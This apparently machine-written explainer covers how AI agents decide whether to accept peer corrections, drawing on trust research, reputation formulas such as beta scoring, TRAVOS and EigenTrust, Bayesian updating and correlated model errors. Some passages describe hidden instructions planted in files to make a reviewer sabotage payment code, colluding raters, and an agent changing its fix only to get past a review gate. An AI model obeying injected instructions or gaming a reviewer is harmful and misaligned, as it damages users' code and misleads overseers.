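# How AI agents decide whether to trust and accept corrections from other agents

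## What it means for one agent to trust another's correction

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over several steps. Most agents now consist of a large language model (a program trained to continue text), written instructions, and tools such as a web browser or a command line. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages while they work on the same task or parts of it. Some of those messages are corrections, in which one agent tells another that its answer is wrong and offers a different one. The agent that receives the correction must keep its answer, replace it, or stop and check. If it chooses badly, the group can produce worse work than its best member would have alone.

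Suppose an online shop's order-history page leaves out each customer's latest order, and a coding agent is asked to fix it. The agent finds a loop that seems to stop one item too early, extends it by one and reports that the bug is fixed. A second agent reviews the change and says that the loop was correct, that the fault is in a function that counts the orders, and that the new version will crash for any customer who hasn't ordered anything yet. The reviewer proposes undoing the change and fixing the counting function instead.

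The coding agent is the receiver because it gave an answer that the reviewer then contradicted. The reviewer is a peer, meaning another agent on the same task with no formal authority over the receiver. Its message counts as a correction whether or not it is right. The reviewer may have found a real fault, or it may have misread the code and could persuade the coding agent to abandon a working fix.

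### Where corrections come from

Review of this kind already exists as a product. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a coding agent that can read a project's code, run commands, change files and tell a developer that a task is done. A reviewer from a different AI provider then reads the finished work and returns a critique. The critique is advisory. It arrives after the agent's answer, and the reviewer cannot change the code. According to *codex-plugin-cc* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI released a plugin on 30 March 2026 that lets Claude Code, a competing coding agent from Anthropic, call OpenAI's Codex for a review. In the research system described in *Agents of Discovery* (2025), a reviewer with no memory of earlier exchanges compares the code with the task description and sends its feedback directly to the agent that wrote the code.

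Agents also correct each other in debates, where several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Each agent both gives and receives criticism. Voting produces corrections only if the agents see the tally and can still change their votes, because otherwise no agent has to decide whether to accept the others' answer. In a chain where one agent plans, another writes and a third tests, a correction usually goes back from the tester that found the fault to the writer that made it.

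### Reliability, trust and reliance

A peer's reliability is how often it is right on a given kind of question. The receiver may not know this rate. Trust is the receiver's estimate of the peer's reliability and good faith. Reliance is the receiver's decision to act on what the peer has said.

Everyday speech does not distinguish trust from reliance, and neither did much of the older research. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people use automated machinery, sorted the competing definitions by treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine and still not switch it on, because there is no time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe the opposite case, in which a client does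 not trust the bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. The coding agent would be in that client's position if its own fix had failed every test and the only alternative came from a mediocre reviewer.

Trust and reliance differ most often because reliance also depends on how much time a check takes and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the coding agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the reviewer is right. It can check by running a test with an empty customer account, which takes 2 units of time and, for simplicity, settles the matter. If accepting a wrong correction would do harm equivalent to losing 10 units of time, accepting it unchecked loses 1 unit on average, so the test is not worth running. If the same dispute were about the code that charges credit cards, where a wrong correction would lose 500 units, the average loss would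 be 50 and the agent should run the test, even though its trust is still 90 percent. In general, a decisive check is worth running when (1 − p) × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the correction is right, L is the loss from accepting a wrong one, and c is the time the check takes.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, state the same principle for language models that work with imperfect partners, and add its converse, that checking an unreliable contribution is a waste if no result could change the decision. For example, if the shop is going to delete the order-history page tomorrow, nobody needs to know which fix was right. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) makes checking part of trust itself. Its account of trust includes both the likelihood that an agent keeps its promises and a "kinetic mistrust", the rate at which others check up on it.

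An observer can see reliance directly by watching whether the agent changes its code, but has to infer trust or ask the agent to report it. Counting accepted corrections therefore measures reliance, and it takes further work to show that the agent accepted them out of trust.

Trust can also exceed the other agent's real capability, which Lee and See call overtrust, or fall short of it, which they call distrust. They call the match between trust and capability calibration. They also say trust should be specific. A reviewer may be excellent at spotting loops that stop too early but very poor at anything to do with databases, so a single overall level of trust would be too low for the loops and too high for the databases.

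### Competence and good faith

Most later work on trust draws on *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about people in workplaces. It defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trusting party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor it. The paper distinguishes this willingness from the perception of the other party that precedes it and from the actual taking of a risk, which follows if the willingness exceeds the perceived risk. A researcher can ask a language model to rate a peer and can observe what it does with the peer's advice, but has no obvious way to measure a willingness between the two. This is a reason to define an agent's trust as an estimate and use "reliance" for the rest.

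The list of what makes someone trustworthy carries over best from the 1995 scheme. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues illustrate these with a mentor. She may know the firm well and deal honestly with everyone, but her junior may still hesitate to tell her about his mistakes because she has no particular attachment to him and might put the company first. A well-meaning mentor who does not know how the firm works could also harm his career.

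A reviewing program can have counterparts of benevolence and integrity without having feelings. The counterpart of benevolence is a match between the receiver's goal and the goal that instructions and training have given the reviewer. If an operator instructs the reviewer to return at least one objection to every change, it will object to correct fixes too, however skilled it is. The counterpart of integrity is a match between what the reviewer reports and what it did. For example, if it cites a failed test, it should have run that test. Benevolence and integrity together make up good faith, and ability is competence.

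Competence and good faith call for different evidence. A reviewer's record of past verdicts is good evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of good faith, because an attacker who plants hidden instructions in the files the reviewer reads can leave it accurate on ninety-nine changes and wrong on the hundredth, which introduces a security flaw in the payment code.

Mayer and colleagues also argue that an employee who finds that a new supervisor shares his attitudes and preferences will see the supervisor as more benevolent. This similarity is not evidence of the supervisor's ability. If agents behave similarly, an agent receiving a correction would give a reviewer built on its own model more credit for good aims, but it still wouldn't know how well the reviewer finds bugs. The inference about aims has some basis when the two agents are copies of one model under the same instructions.

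Some trust comes from the receiver alone, before it has any information about the other party. Mayer and colleagues call this the propensity to trust. People differ in it, and language models may well differ too in how readily they yield to a stranger by default. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* notes that very simple technical systems often have nothing better than a 50-50 guess to start from.

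### The two mistakes

The coding agent can accept a wrong correction and replace a working fix with a broken one, or it can reject a right correction and let the page crash for new customers despite a reviewer's warning. People make both mistakes with machines. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

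| | The agent adopts the correction | The agent keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Its answer was right, the correction is wrong** | Mistake: it accepts a wrong correction (over-reliance) | Correct: it resists |
| **Its answer was wrong, the correction is right** | Correct: it is receptive | Mistake: it refuses a right correction (under-reliance) |

The table comes from research on people who take advice from AI, where *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names each of the four cells. Each row yields a rate. Resistance is the share of initially correct answers that a receiver keeps when peers assert a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of initially wrong answers that it replaces when peers assert the right one. Both rates are needed because an agent can score perfectly on one without judging the corrections it receives. An agent that always gives way has perfect receptivity but no resistance,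 and a stubborn agent has the reverse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

To fill in the table, a researcher needs the receiver's first answer, the correction and the final answer, in that order. Schemmer and colleagues require the first answer because without it, researchers can't tell whether a peer talked the agent into an error or the agent would have made the same error alone. They exclude cases where the adviser and receiver agreed from the start, since those cases don't show whether the receiver relied on the adviser or on itself. The table also doesn't cover disputes in which both sides are wrong. These happen fairly often in software. For example, the missing order may be due to a third fault that neither agent has looked at.

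How much the receiver can achieve depends on the kind of errors the peer makes. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random and nothing signals when they occur, the receiver does best by always following a peer that is better on average and never following one that is worse. Judging case by case helps only when the errors have a pattern that the receiver can learn to recognise.

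### Behaviour that resembles trust

An agent may adopt a correction for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as conformity, which means adopting an answer because peers give it. Suppose three reviewers repeat the objection to the loop. Their three opinions can be better evidence than one if they reached them separately and are usually right, and an agent that weighs those conditions is exercising trust. A conforming agent would be swayed just as much by three reviewers with poor track records. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) treats conformity in language models as a separate problem from the failure to build trust from a peer's history.

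Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear. Pleasing a user has at least some benefit, because the user sets the task and judges the result, while a peer agent does neither. A model can still yield to a peer as it would to a user, because a developer may put the peer's message where the user's words normally go.

Obedience also differs from trust. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. He takes little risk, so his cooperation is weak evidence of trust. Many agent systems have something like a manager. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) describes CodeAgent, which divides code review among specialised agents under a supervisory agent. Vaughan mentions an experimental review gate in OpenAI's plugin that can block Claude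 Code. A coding agent may change its fix to get past such a gate even if it judges the reviewer to be wrong.

### What the receiver can go by

Before it decides, the coding agent can look at the content of the message, at the reviewer's record and at the reviewer's identity.

Of these, only the content concerns the dispute itself. The reviewer claims that the new version crashes for customers without orders, and the coding agent can run that case. Evidence that the receiver can check for itself requires hardly any trust, but much of a message is not evidence of this kind. A confident tone or a long explanation may sway the receiver whether or not the claim is true. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) opens with an agent's suggestion that a developer rejected as incorrect, even though it came with a detailed explanation. A tidy verdict also doesn't prove that the reviewer read the whole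 change. Xu and Chen count a review only if their software can confirm that the complete material reached the reviewer.

A track record is the receiver's evidence of how often a peer was right before. The receiver may have gathered it in earlier disputes, or it may have only the peer's reputation, meaning the shared opinion of a group, which Debnath et al. (2025) distinguish from trust in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* Either way, someone must have found out afterwards who was right. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) proposes keeping such a record for every agent in a system while also assessing individual messages. It is less clear what the record should attach to when each review comes from a fresh copy of a model with an empty memory. The receiver then has to decide whether an earlier copy's record applies to the current copy, to every copy of that model, or only to copies with the same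 instructions and tools.

Identity is what the receiver knows or is told about who the peer is, such as its model name, the company that made it, or a role like "senior security reviewer". These labels are easy to fake, but a true one can be useful because it may lead to a record that others have compiled about the peer, or reveal that both agents are built on the same model and so tend to make the same mistakes. A coding agent that learns its reviewer shares its model can better anticipate the reviewer's errors. But it may also accept the correction more readily because of the similarity, and any acceptance beyond what the reviewer's reliability justifies is favouritism.

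## How a track record becomes a trust score

Computer scientists studied trust between agents long before agents ran on language models. Their agents were ordinary programs that traded or shared files. A programmer wrote the trust rule into each one, so anyone could see from the code how a past outcome changed the next decision. This research doesn't establish whether a language model does anything similar with a history in its prompt.

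In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) defined trust simply enough to build into an artificial agent. He distinguished basic trust, an agent's readiness to trust in general, from general trust in one particular agent and situational trust in that agent for a particular task. A coding agent might trust strangers a little, trust its usual reviewer a lot, and hardly trust that reviewer at all on database code. The agent cooperates if its situational trust exceeds a cooperation threshold, which depends on the risk and the other agent's competence. Marsh's agents also differ in disposition. An optimist uses the highest trust that its memory of the other agent supports and a pessimist uses the lowest, so two agents with identical memories of a reviewer can decide differently.

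### Counting right and wrong corrections

Later models took the trust value itself from statistics. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed theirs for online markets, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, but the arithmetic works for any outcome that can go well or badly. Suppose a reviewer has sent the coding agent ten corrections, and later tests showed that eight were right. With r good outcomes and s bad ones, the expected reliability is

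(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

which gives 9/12, or 0.75, and not the raw share of 0.8. A reviewer with no history gets 1/2. One right correction out of one gives 2/3, where the raw share would already be a perfect 1.

The formula treats the reviewer's true reliability, p, as an unknown number between 0 and 1, and assumes that every value is equally likely before any evidence. A reviewer with reliability p would produce a given sequence of r right and s wrong corrections with probability p^r × (1 − p)^s. Weighting each value of p by how probable it makes the record gives a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and the formula is the mean of that distribution. In effect, the receiver starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which affect the score less as real outcomes accumulate.

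If a correction found a real fault but proposed a broken fix, the coding agent could record half a success and half a failure. Jøsang and Ismail also let feedback on valuable transactions carry more weight, so a review of payment code could count for more than a review of a button's colour. If the coding agent tests only the corrections that look doubtful, its record will mostly cover those, and the reviewer will seem less reliable than it is.

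### The amount of evidence behind a score

A reviewer that was right 2 times out of 2 scores 0.75, and so does one that was right 8 times out of 10 or 74 times out of 98. The longer records are more informative. One wrong correction would lower the first reviewer's score to 0.60 but the third's only to 0.74.

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a trust model for agents with different owners, therefore attaches a confidence value to each score. Confidence is the probability that the peer's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the estimate, calculated as the area under the beta curve within that margin. With a margin of 0.1, the three records above give confidences of about 0.34, 0.58 and 0.98. When confidence falls below a set minimum, an agent running TRAVOS asks other agents about the peer.

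*FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) uses a cruder measure that also accounts for consistency. Its reliability value rises in proportion to the number of ratings, up to a set ceiling, and drops if the ratings vary widely. A reviewer that alternates between excellent and useless reviews gets a lower reliability value than one that is always mediocre, even if their average ratings match.

### Letting old evidence fade

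A long record becomes misleading if the peer's behavior changes, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before the receiver records a new outcome, it multiplies both running totals by λ. With λ at 0.9, an outcome that is ten corrections old counts for about a third of a new one.

Suppose the reviewer gets 25 corrections right, then its operator installs a faulty update and every later correction is wrong. Without forgetting, the score is 0.96 before the update, is still 0.70 after ten wrong corrections, and falls below one half only at the 26th. With λ at 0.9, the score is 0.91 before the update, falls below one half at the seventh wrong correction, and reaches 0.36 at the tenth.

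Forgetting also discards good evidence. With λ at 0.9, the two totals together can't exceed 10, so even a flawless reviewer can't score above about 0.92. If λ is 0, only the latest outcome counts and the ceiling is 2/3. Jøsang and Ismail suggest setting λ by how quickly the operator expects peers to change, which is hard to know in advance. TRAVOS has no forgetting. Teacy and colleagues assume that an agent's behaviour stays constant, but call this assumption unsafe in many cases.

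### Reports from other agents

If the coding agent has little experience with a reviewer, it can ask agents that have more. In the beta system, it adds their counts to its own. According to Teacy and colleagues, this is as good as first-hand experience if the reviewer behaves the same towards everyone and those agents report truthfully. The reports must also be independent. If three agents watched the same ten reviews, adding their counts would give thirty observations when there were only ten.

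Truthfulness is the harder condition to meet, and a liar can claim to have seen a great deal. In an example from *TRAVOS*, the honest evidence about an agent gives a score of 0.66. Adding a single report equivalent to about 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures lowers the score to 0.51.

Jøsang and Ismail's rule weights a report by the reputation of the agent that sent it. If a witness with a record of 8 good and 2 bad outcomes reports 8 good and 2 bad outcomes for the reviewer, the report counts as only 2 good and 0.5 bad outcomes, so ten second-hand observations are reduced to 2.5. The reduction is large because the rule accounts for both the witness's failures and the remaining doubt about the witness.

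In TRAVOS the discount depends on how accurate the witness's earlier reports were. If the witness gives the reviewer a score of 0.75, the coding agent looks up earlier cases where this witness scored an agent between 0.6 and 0.8, and counts how those agents then performed. If 7 of 10 outcomes were good, it builds a beta curve from the 7 good and 3 bad outcomes and finds that about 54 percent of the area under the curve lies between 0.6 and 0.8. It treats this share as the probability that the report is accurate. It then moves the report 46 percent of the way back towards knowing nothing, which leaves about 2.2 good outcomes and 0.8 bad ones. If only 2 of the 10 outcomes had been good, the share would be under 1 percent and the report would have almost no effect.

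This is the better basis for a discount, since a reviewer can be excellent at finding bugs and poor at judging other reviewers, but it requires a history with each witness. Teacy and colleagues compared this method, TRAVOS, with a version of the beta system that discards reports far from the average, using a simulated market of 101 providers and 20 witnesses. When half the witnesses lied as misleadingly as they could, both methods still beat a fixed guess of 0.5 for every provider, and TRAVOS improved as it gained experience with the witnesses. When all of them lied, both did worse than the fixed guess.

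### EigenTrust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes a way to give each member of a file-sharing network one score that draws on everyone's experience. Malicious members of these networks answered requests with fake files. The method assumes that a member that provides good files will also be honest about others, so it weights each member's opinions by that member's own score. Because each score depends on other members' scores, the algorithm computes them all together.

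It has three steps. Each agent i first takes its good outcomes with agent j minus its bad ones, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides by the total over all the agents it has rated, so that its opinions, c_ij, add up to 1. This stops an agent from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings. Finally the network repeats the calculation

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a p

until the scores stop changing. Here t is the list of scores, C is the table of opinions, and Cᵀ is that table with rows and columns exchanged, which adds up what each agent receives. The list p shares out a fixed amount of trust among a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders, and a sets how large that amount is.

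In a group of three agents, A is pre-trusted and a = 0.2. A has had 6 more good outcomes than bad ones with B, and 2 more with C, so its opinions are 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. B has had equally good experiences with A and C, so it gives each 0.5. C has had 3 more good outcomes than bad ones with A, but 2 more bad than good with B. The negative balance becomes zero, so A gets all of C's trust.

| Round | A | B | C |
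|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Settled | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

In the first round, A passes on 80 percent of its trust, three quarters of it to B and one quarter to C, and receives the fixed 0.2 back. In the second round, half of B's 0.60 and all of C's 0.20 go toward A's score, for a total of 0.50. A's new score is 80 percent of that total plus the fixed 0.2, or 0.60. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, Kamvar and colleagues found that the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

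B's score of 0.29 ranks B against the other agents, since the scores always add up to 1. It is not the probability that B is right. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that two agents with equal scores may both be excellent or both be mediocre. Subtracting bad outcomes from good ones also loses information, since a peer with 106 good outcomes and 100 bad ones gets the same local score as a peer with 6 good and none bad. EigenTrust can therefore help an agent choose which of several reviewers to ask, but the beta estimate is a more useful starting point for deciding whether to accept a particular correction.

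### Newcomers and uneven skills

Each model has to give a new reviewer some score, even though it has no record. The beta system gives it 0.5. EigenTrust gives it zero, the same as a peer with a terrible record, but sends 10 percent of requests to peers with a score of zero so that newcomers can build a record. FIRE lets a newcomer present references, which are ratings from its earlier partners. Huynh and colleagues expect references to overstate performance because the newcomer will show only its best ones, but references are available after a few jobs and the receiver doesn't have to find witnesses.

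A reviewer that is better at some kinds of correction than others needs a separate record for each kind. Suppose it was right on 18 of 20 corrections about loops and 2 of 10 about databases. A single record gives a score of 0.66, whereas separate records give 0.86 for loops and 0.25 for databases. Teacy and colleagues recommend assessing an agent separately for each kind of obligation, and FIRE stores each rating under a specific heading, such as quality or delivery. But separate records each contain less evidence. A reviewer with a hundred past corrections across fifty kinds of fault averages only two per kind, which is little more evidence than there is for a newcomer.

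### Changed names and colluding raters

A reviewer that was right on 2 out of 10 corrections has a beta score of 0.25. If it comes back under a new name, its score rises to 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail avoid this problem by assuming that the system authenticates every agent and that no agent can change its identity.

In EigenTrust, newcomers start with a trust score of zero, so an attacker gains nothing directly by taking a new name. But the system sets aside 10 percent of requests for newcomers. An attacker with thousands of names can capture nearly all of those requests, discard each name after one fake file, and crowd out honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues propose making names harder to obtain, for example by requiring newcomers to solve a puzzle that a computer can't. Among AI agents, such a puzzle would keep out honest newcomers too, so a different barrier would be needed, such as a deposit.

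Colluding agents can also manufacture a good record. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales first.

EigenTrust uses the pre-trusted peers to defend against this. Suppose two honest agents rate only each other, two colluders do the same, and all four start with equal trust. If a is zero, the colluders keep half of the trust forever. If a is 0.2 and one of the honest agents is pre-trusted, the colluders' share shrinks by a fifth each round, towards zero. But if the pre-trusted agent gives a tenth of its own trust to one colluder, the colluders end up with 19 percent of the total, because they keep passing the trust they receive back and forth.

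Simulations by Kamvar and colleagues show the same strength and weakness. With 40 percent of peers colluding, about 87 percent of downloads were fake when peers chose their sources at random, and about 10 percent when they used EigenTrust. Honest peers' mistakes accounted for most of that 10 percent. The colluders did better when they earned some real trust. Those that supplied good files half of the time raised the share of fakes to 28 percent. Colluding groups were more efficient still when some members supplied only good files and used the trust they earned to vouch for the rest.

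Kamvar and colleagues concede that EigenTrust does not address a peer that sends one virus in every hundred files. No average of past outcomes could do much about such a peer, because its beta score is 0.99 just before the hundredth file.

### What the record belongs to

All of these models depend on verifying that the current reviewer is the agent that earned the record. This is a legitimate use of identity. It requires only a name that the reviewer can't discard and other agents can't use, so the receiver doesn't need a view about what kind of agent the reviewer is.

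Some developers are now trying to supply such names for AI agents. According to Singh (2026), authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed a standard in August 2025. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines an identity registry on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), a reputation registry for feedback about each agent, and a validation registry for independent checks, such as validators running the same job again. The standard doesn't prescribe a trust formula. Ethereum expects most scoring to happen outside the blockchain, in specialised services, so a service could apply the beta formula or EigenTrust to the stored feedback.

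The registry makes an agent's identity a transferable token, so an operator could sell an agent's name to someone who runs quite different software under it. Anyone who looked only at the name would credit the new software with the old record. The same thing can happen without a sale if the operator changes the agent's language model. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature doesn't include the model it uses, although a different model can change its behaviour considerably. Forgetting would eventually correct the score, but only after a run of bad outcomes. If the record named the model and its version, the receiver could start a new count on the day of the change.

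An agent's model name or owner can also affect its score before it has any record. In FIRE, a component called role-based trust lets an agent's owner write rules, such as one that sets a higher expected performance for agents from the same organisation. Teacy and colleagues also let a receiver start from prior information when it has few observations. If other agents from the same maker have performed well, the coding agent could give a new reviewer from that maker two extra imaginary successes, so the reviewer starts at 0.75 instead of 0.5.

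In the beta model, the effect of this head start shrinks as the record grows. If the reviewer is right only 2 times in 10, its score is 0.36 with the head start and 0.25 without it. At 20 right out of 100, the scores are 0.22 and 0.21. In FIRE, the rule always keeps some influence because the weight of direct experience has a ceiling. If the two components are equally important to the owner and the rule has a reliability of 0.5, the rule still supplies a third of the combined score after a thousand consistent ratings. A receiver shows favouritism if it keeps giving this much credit to a shared owner after a long record has shown that the peer is poor.

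## How far a correction should move an agent

When the reviewer contradicts the coding agent, the agent should weigh both its estimate of the reviewer's reliability and the reasons it had for its own answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two, so we can judge what agents actually do against it.

### One correction from an independent peer

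Suppose a bug has four possible causes, A, B, C and D, and only one is real. After reading the code, the agent gives A a 70 percent chance and each of the others 10 percent. The reviewer, which hasn't seen the agent's answer, says B. Let r be the reviewer's reliability, meaning the probability that it names the real cause. Assume that its mistakes are independent of the agent's and that, when it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the three wrong causes.

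If B is the real cause, the reviewer says B with probability r. If A is the real cause, B is one of three possible mistakes, so the reviewer says B with probability (1 − r)/3. The same holds for C and D. The agent multiplies each of these by the chance it gave that cause beforehand:

- A: 0.7 × (1 − r)/3
- B: 0.1 × r
- C and D: 0.1 × (1 − r)/3 each

Dividing each product by the total of all four gives the new probabilities. If r is 0.8, B rises to about 57 percent and A falls to 33, so the agent should switch. If r is 0.6, A falls from 70 to 52 percent and B rises to 33, so the agent should keep its answer, but with less confidence. B overtakes A when 0.1 × r is greater than 0.7 × (1 − r)/3, which simplifies to r > 0.7.

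This threshold equals the agent's confidence in A because the agent spread its remaining doubt evenly. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a similar rule, under which a model hands a decision to an expert when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's highest probability for any answer. But that rule applies before the expert answers. Once the agent knows that the reviewer said B, the probability it had given B matters too. If it had given A 70 percent and B 25 percent, it would switch if the reviewer's reliability were above 0.48. With A still at 70 percent but B at only 2 percent, the reliability would have to be above 0.92.

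The agent can use the beta score as r. For a single correction, only the score matters, not the amount of evidence behind it. But when deciding whether a test is worth running, the agent should use the 57 percent rather than the reviewer's 0.8, because only the 57 percent accounts for the agent's own reasons for choosing A.

An agent that is right only half the time when it claims 70 percent confidence will reject too many good corrections, even if it applies the formula correctly.

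It also goes wrong if the agent misjudges what the reviewer would have said in other circumstances. Suppose an operator has instructed the reviewer to object to every answer. The reviewer still names B 80 percent of the time when B is the cause, but it can never name A, so when A is right it has to name one of the other three. The agent's confidence in A should then stay at 70 percent, because the reviewer would have objected whether or not A was right. The objection only helps the agent distinguish among the alternatives, raising B from 10 percent to 24 and lowering C and D.

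### When the peer shares the receiver's mistakes

Two agents built on the same model probably won't make independent mistakes. The effect of this dependence is easiest to calculate for a question with two possible answers, such as whether the original loop was correct. Over many such questions, the receiver (agent A) is right with probability pA, the peer (agent B) is right with probability pB, and both are right with probability c.

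When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The peer alone is right in pB − c of all cases, because c of its successes are ones that the receiver shares. The receiver alone is right in pA − c. Given that they disagree, the odds that the peer is the one who is right are therefore

(pB − c) / (pA − c)

| Receiver right | Peer right | Both right | They disagree | Peer right when they disagree |
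|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 64% (independent) | 32% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 76% | 8% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% | 56% (independent) | 38% | 37% |
| 80% | 70% | 65% | 20% | 25% |

If the two agents are equally accurate, the top and bottom of the fraction are the same, so each agent is equally likely to be right when they disagree. Correlation between their errors makes disagreements rarer but doesn't change these odds. Shared origin alone therefore gives the receiver no reason to favour or discount a single correction.

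When two agents differ in accuracy, correlated errors make the weaker one less likely to be right when they disagree. In the last row of the table, the weaker peer gets 70 of 100 questions right, but the receiver also gets 65 of those right, so only the peer is right on 5 questions and only the receiver is right on 15. If the two accuracies in that row were swapped, the peer would be right in 75 percent of disagreements, compared with 63 percent if their errors were independent. A receiver should therefore defer more to a more accurate agent that shares its mistakes than to an equally accurate one whose errors are independent of its own.

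These figures follow from the stated assumptions and do not describe any particular system. They treat the accuracies and the overlap as known averages, and they leave out anything the receiver could learn from the dispute itself, such as whether the reviewer's explanation passes a test. If there are more than two options, the formula still gives the odds between the two answers, but both agents may be wrong. The peer's track record is not enough to find c, which requires a set of marked questions that both agents have answered.

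### Several peers that agree

An agent has a much stronger reason to discount corrections for shared origin when several peers agree with one another. Suppose the coding agent is 80 percent sure of its answer to a two-option question, and three reviewers, each right 70 percent of the time, all contradict it. Their errors are independent of the agent's. One such objection multiplies the odds that the agent is wrong by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which raises the chance that it is wrong from 20 to 37 percent. If the reviewers' errors are also independent of one another, three objections multiply the odds by 12.7 and raise that chance to 76 percent, so the agent should accept the correction.

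If the three reviewers always answer alike, the second and third add no information and the chance stays at 37 percent. Even partial dependence removes most of the benefit of extra reviewers. If the reviewers share a single answer half the time and answer separately otherwise, their agreement raises the chance only to 44 percent, so the agent should keep its answer.

Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, shows that a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and the votes are independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) notes that dependence between votes can reduce this gain, and cites experiments in which people, alone and in small groups, often treated correlated signals as independent.

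Copies of one model are an extreme example of shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates of unfamiliar quantities. On any given question, the copies' answers scattered almost independently around the model's average answer, but that average could be far from the truth, and every copy shared that error. Asking more copies therefore gives a more precise estimate of the model's average answer without bringing it closer to the truth. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning problems, where resampling one model reproduces its errors.

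If the coding agent is itself a copy of the same model, disagreement from three other copies still suggests that its answer was unusual for this model. If the model's usual answer is more accurate than a single attempt, the agent has a reason to adopt the usual answer. But it should not treat the three objections as three independent reviews of the code.

### How much language models' errors overlap

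Researchers measure shared errors in two main ways. They count how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, or they correlate errors across all questions to see whether the models fail on the same ones. The correlation is closer to what the receiver needs, because the disagreement formula depends on whether two agents fail on the same questions.

When two language models both answer a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, whose questions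 mostly have more options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions themselves, because a tempting wrong option can attract any model. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to remove this effect in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were, then measured how much the pair agreed beyond that. Averaged across ten benchmarks, agreement still exceeded chance by a modest amount, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

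Models with a shared origin usually overlap more in their errors. In the study of numerical estimates, which covered 15 small models, errors correlated at about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found average correlations of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. By its estimate, the 17 models together were worth fewer than three independent voters. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on the HuggingFace leaderboard and 2 on Helm, after allowing for the models' accuracy. On HuggingFace, a shared base architecture added about 8 points.

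But a model's maker or family is a poor substitute for measuring how much its errors overlap with another model's. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a judge from Google's Gemma family was expected to make different errors from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Instead, their errors were more similar than those of the large Qwen model and a smaller Qwen model. That comparison involved very few models, so it shows only that the usual pattern has exceptions.

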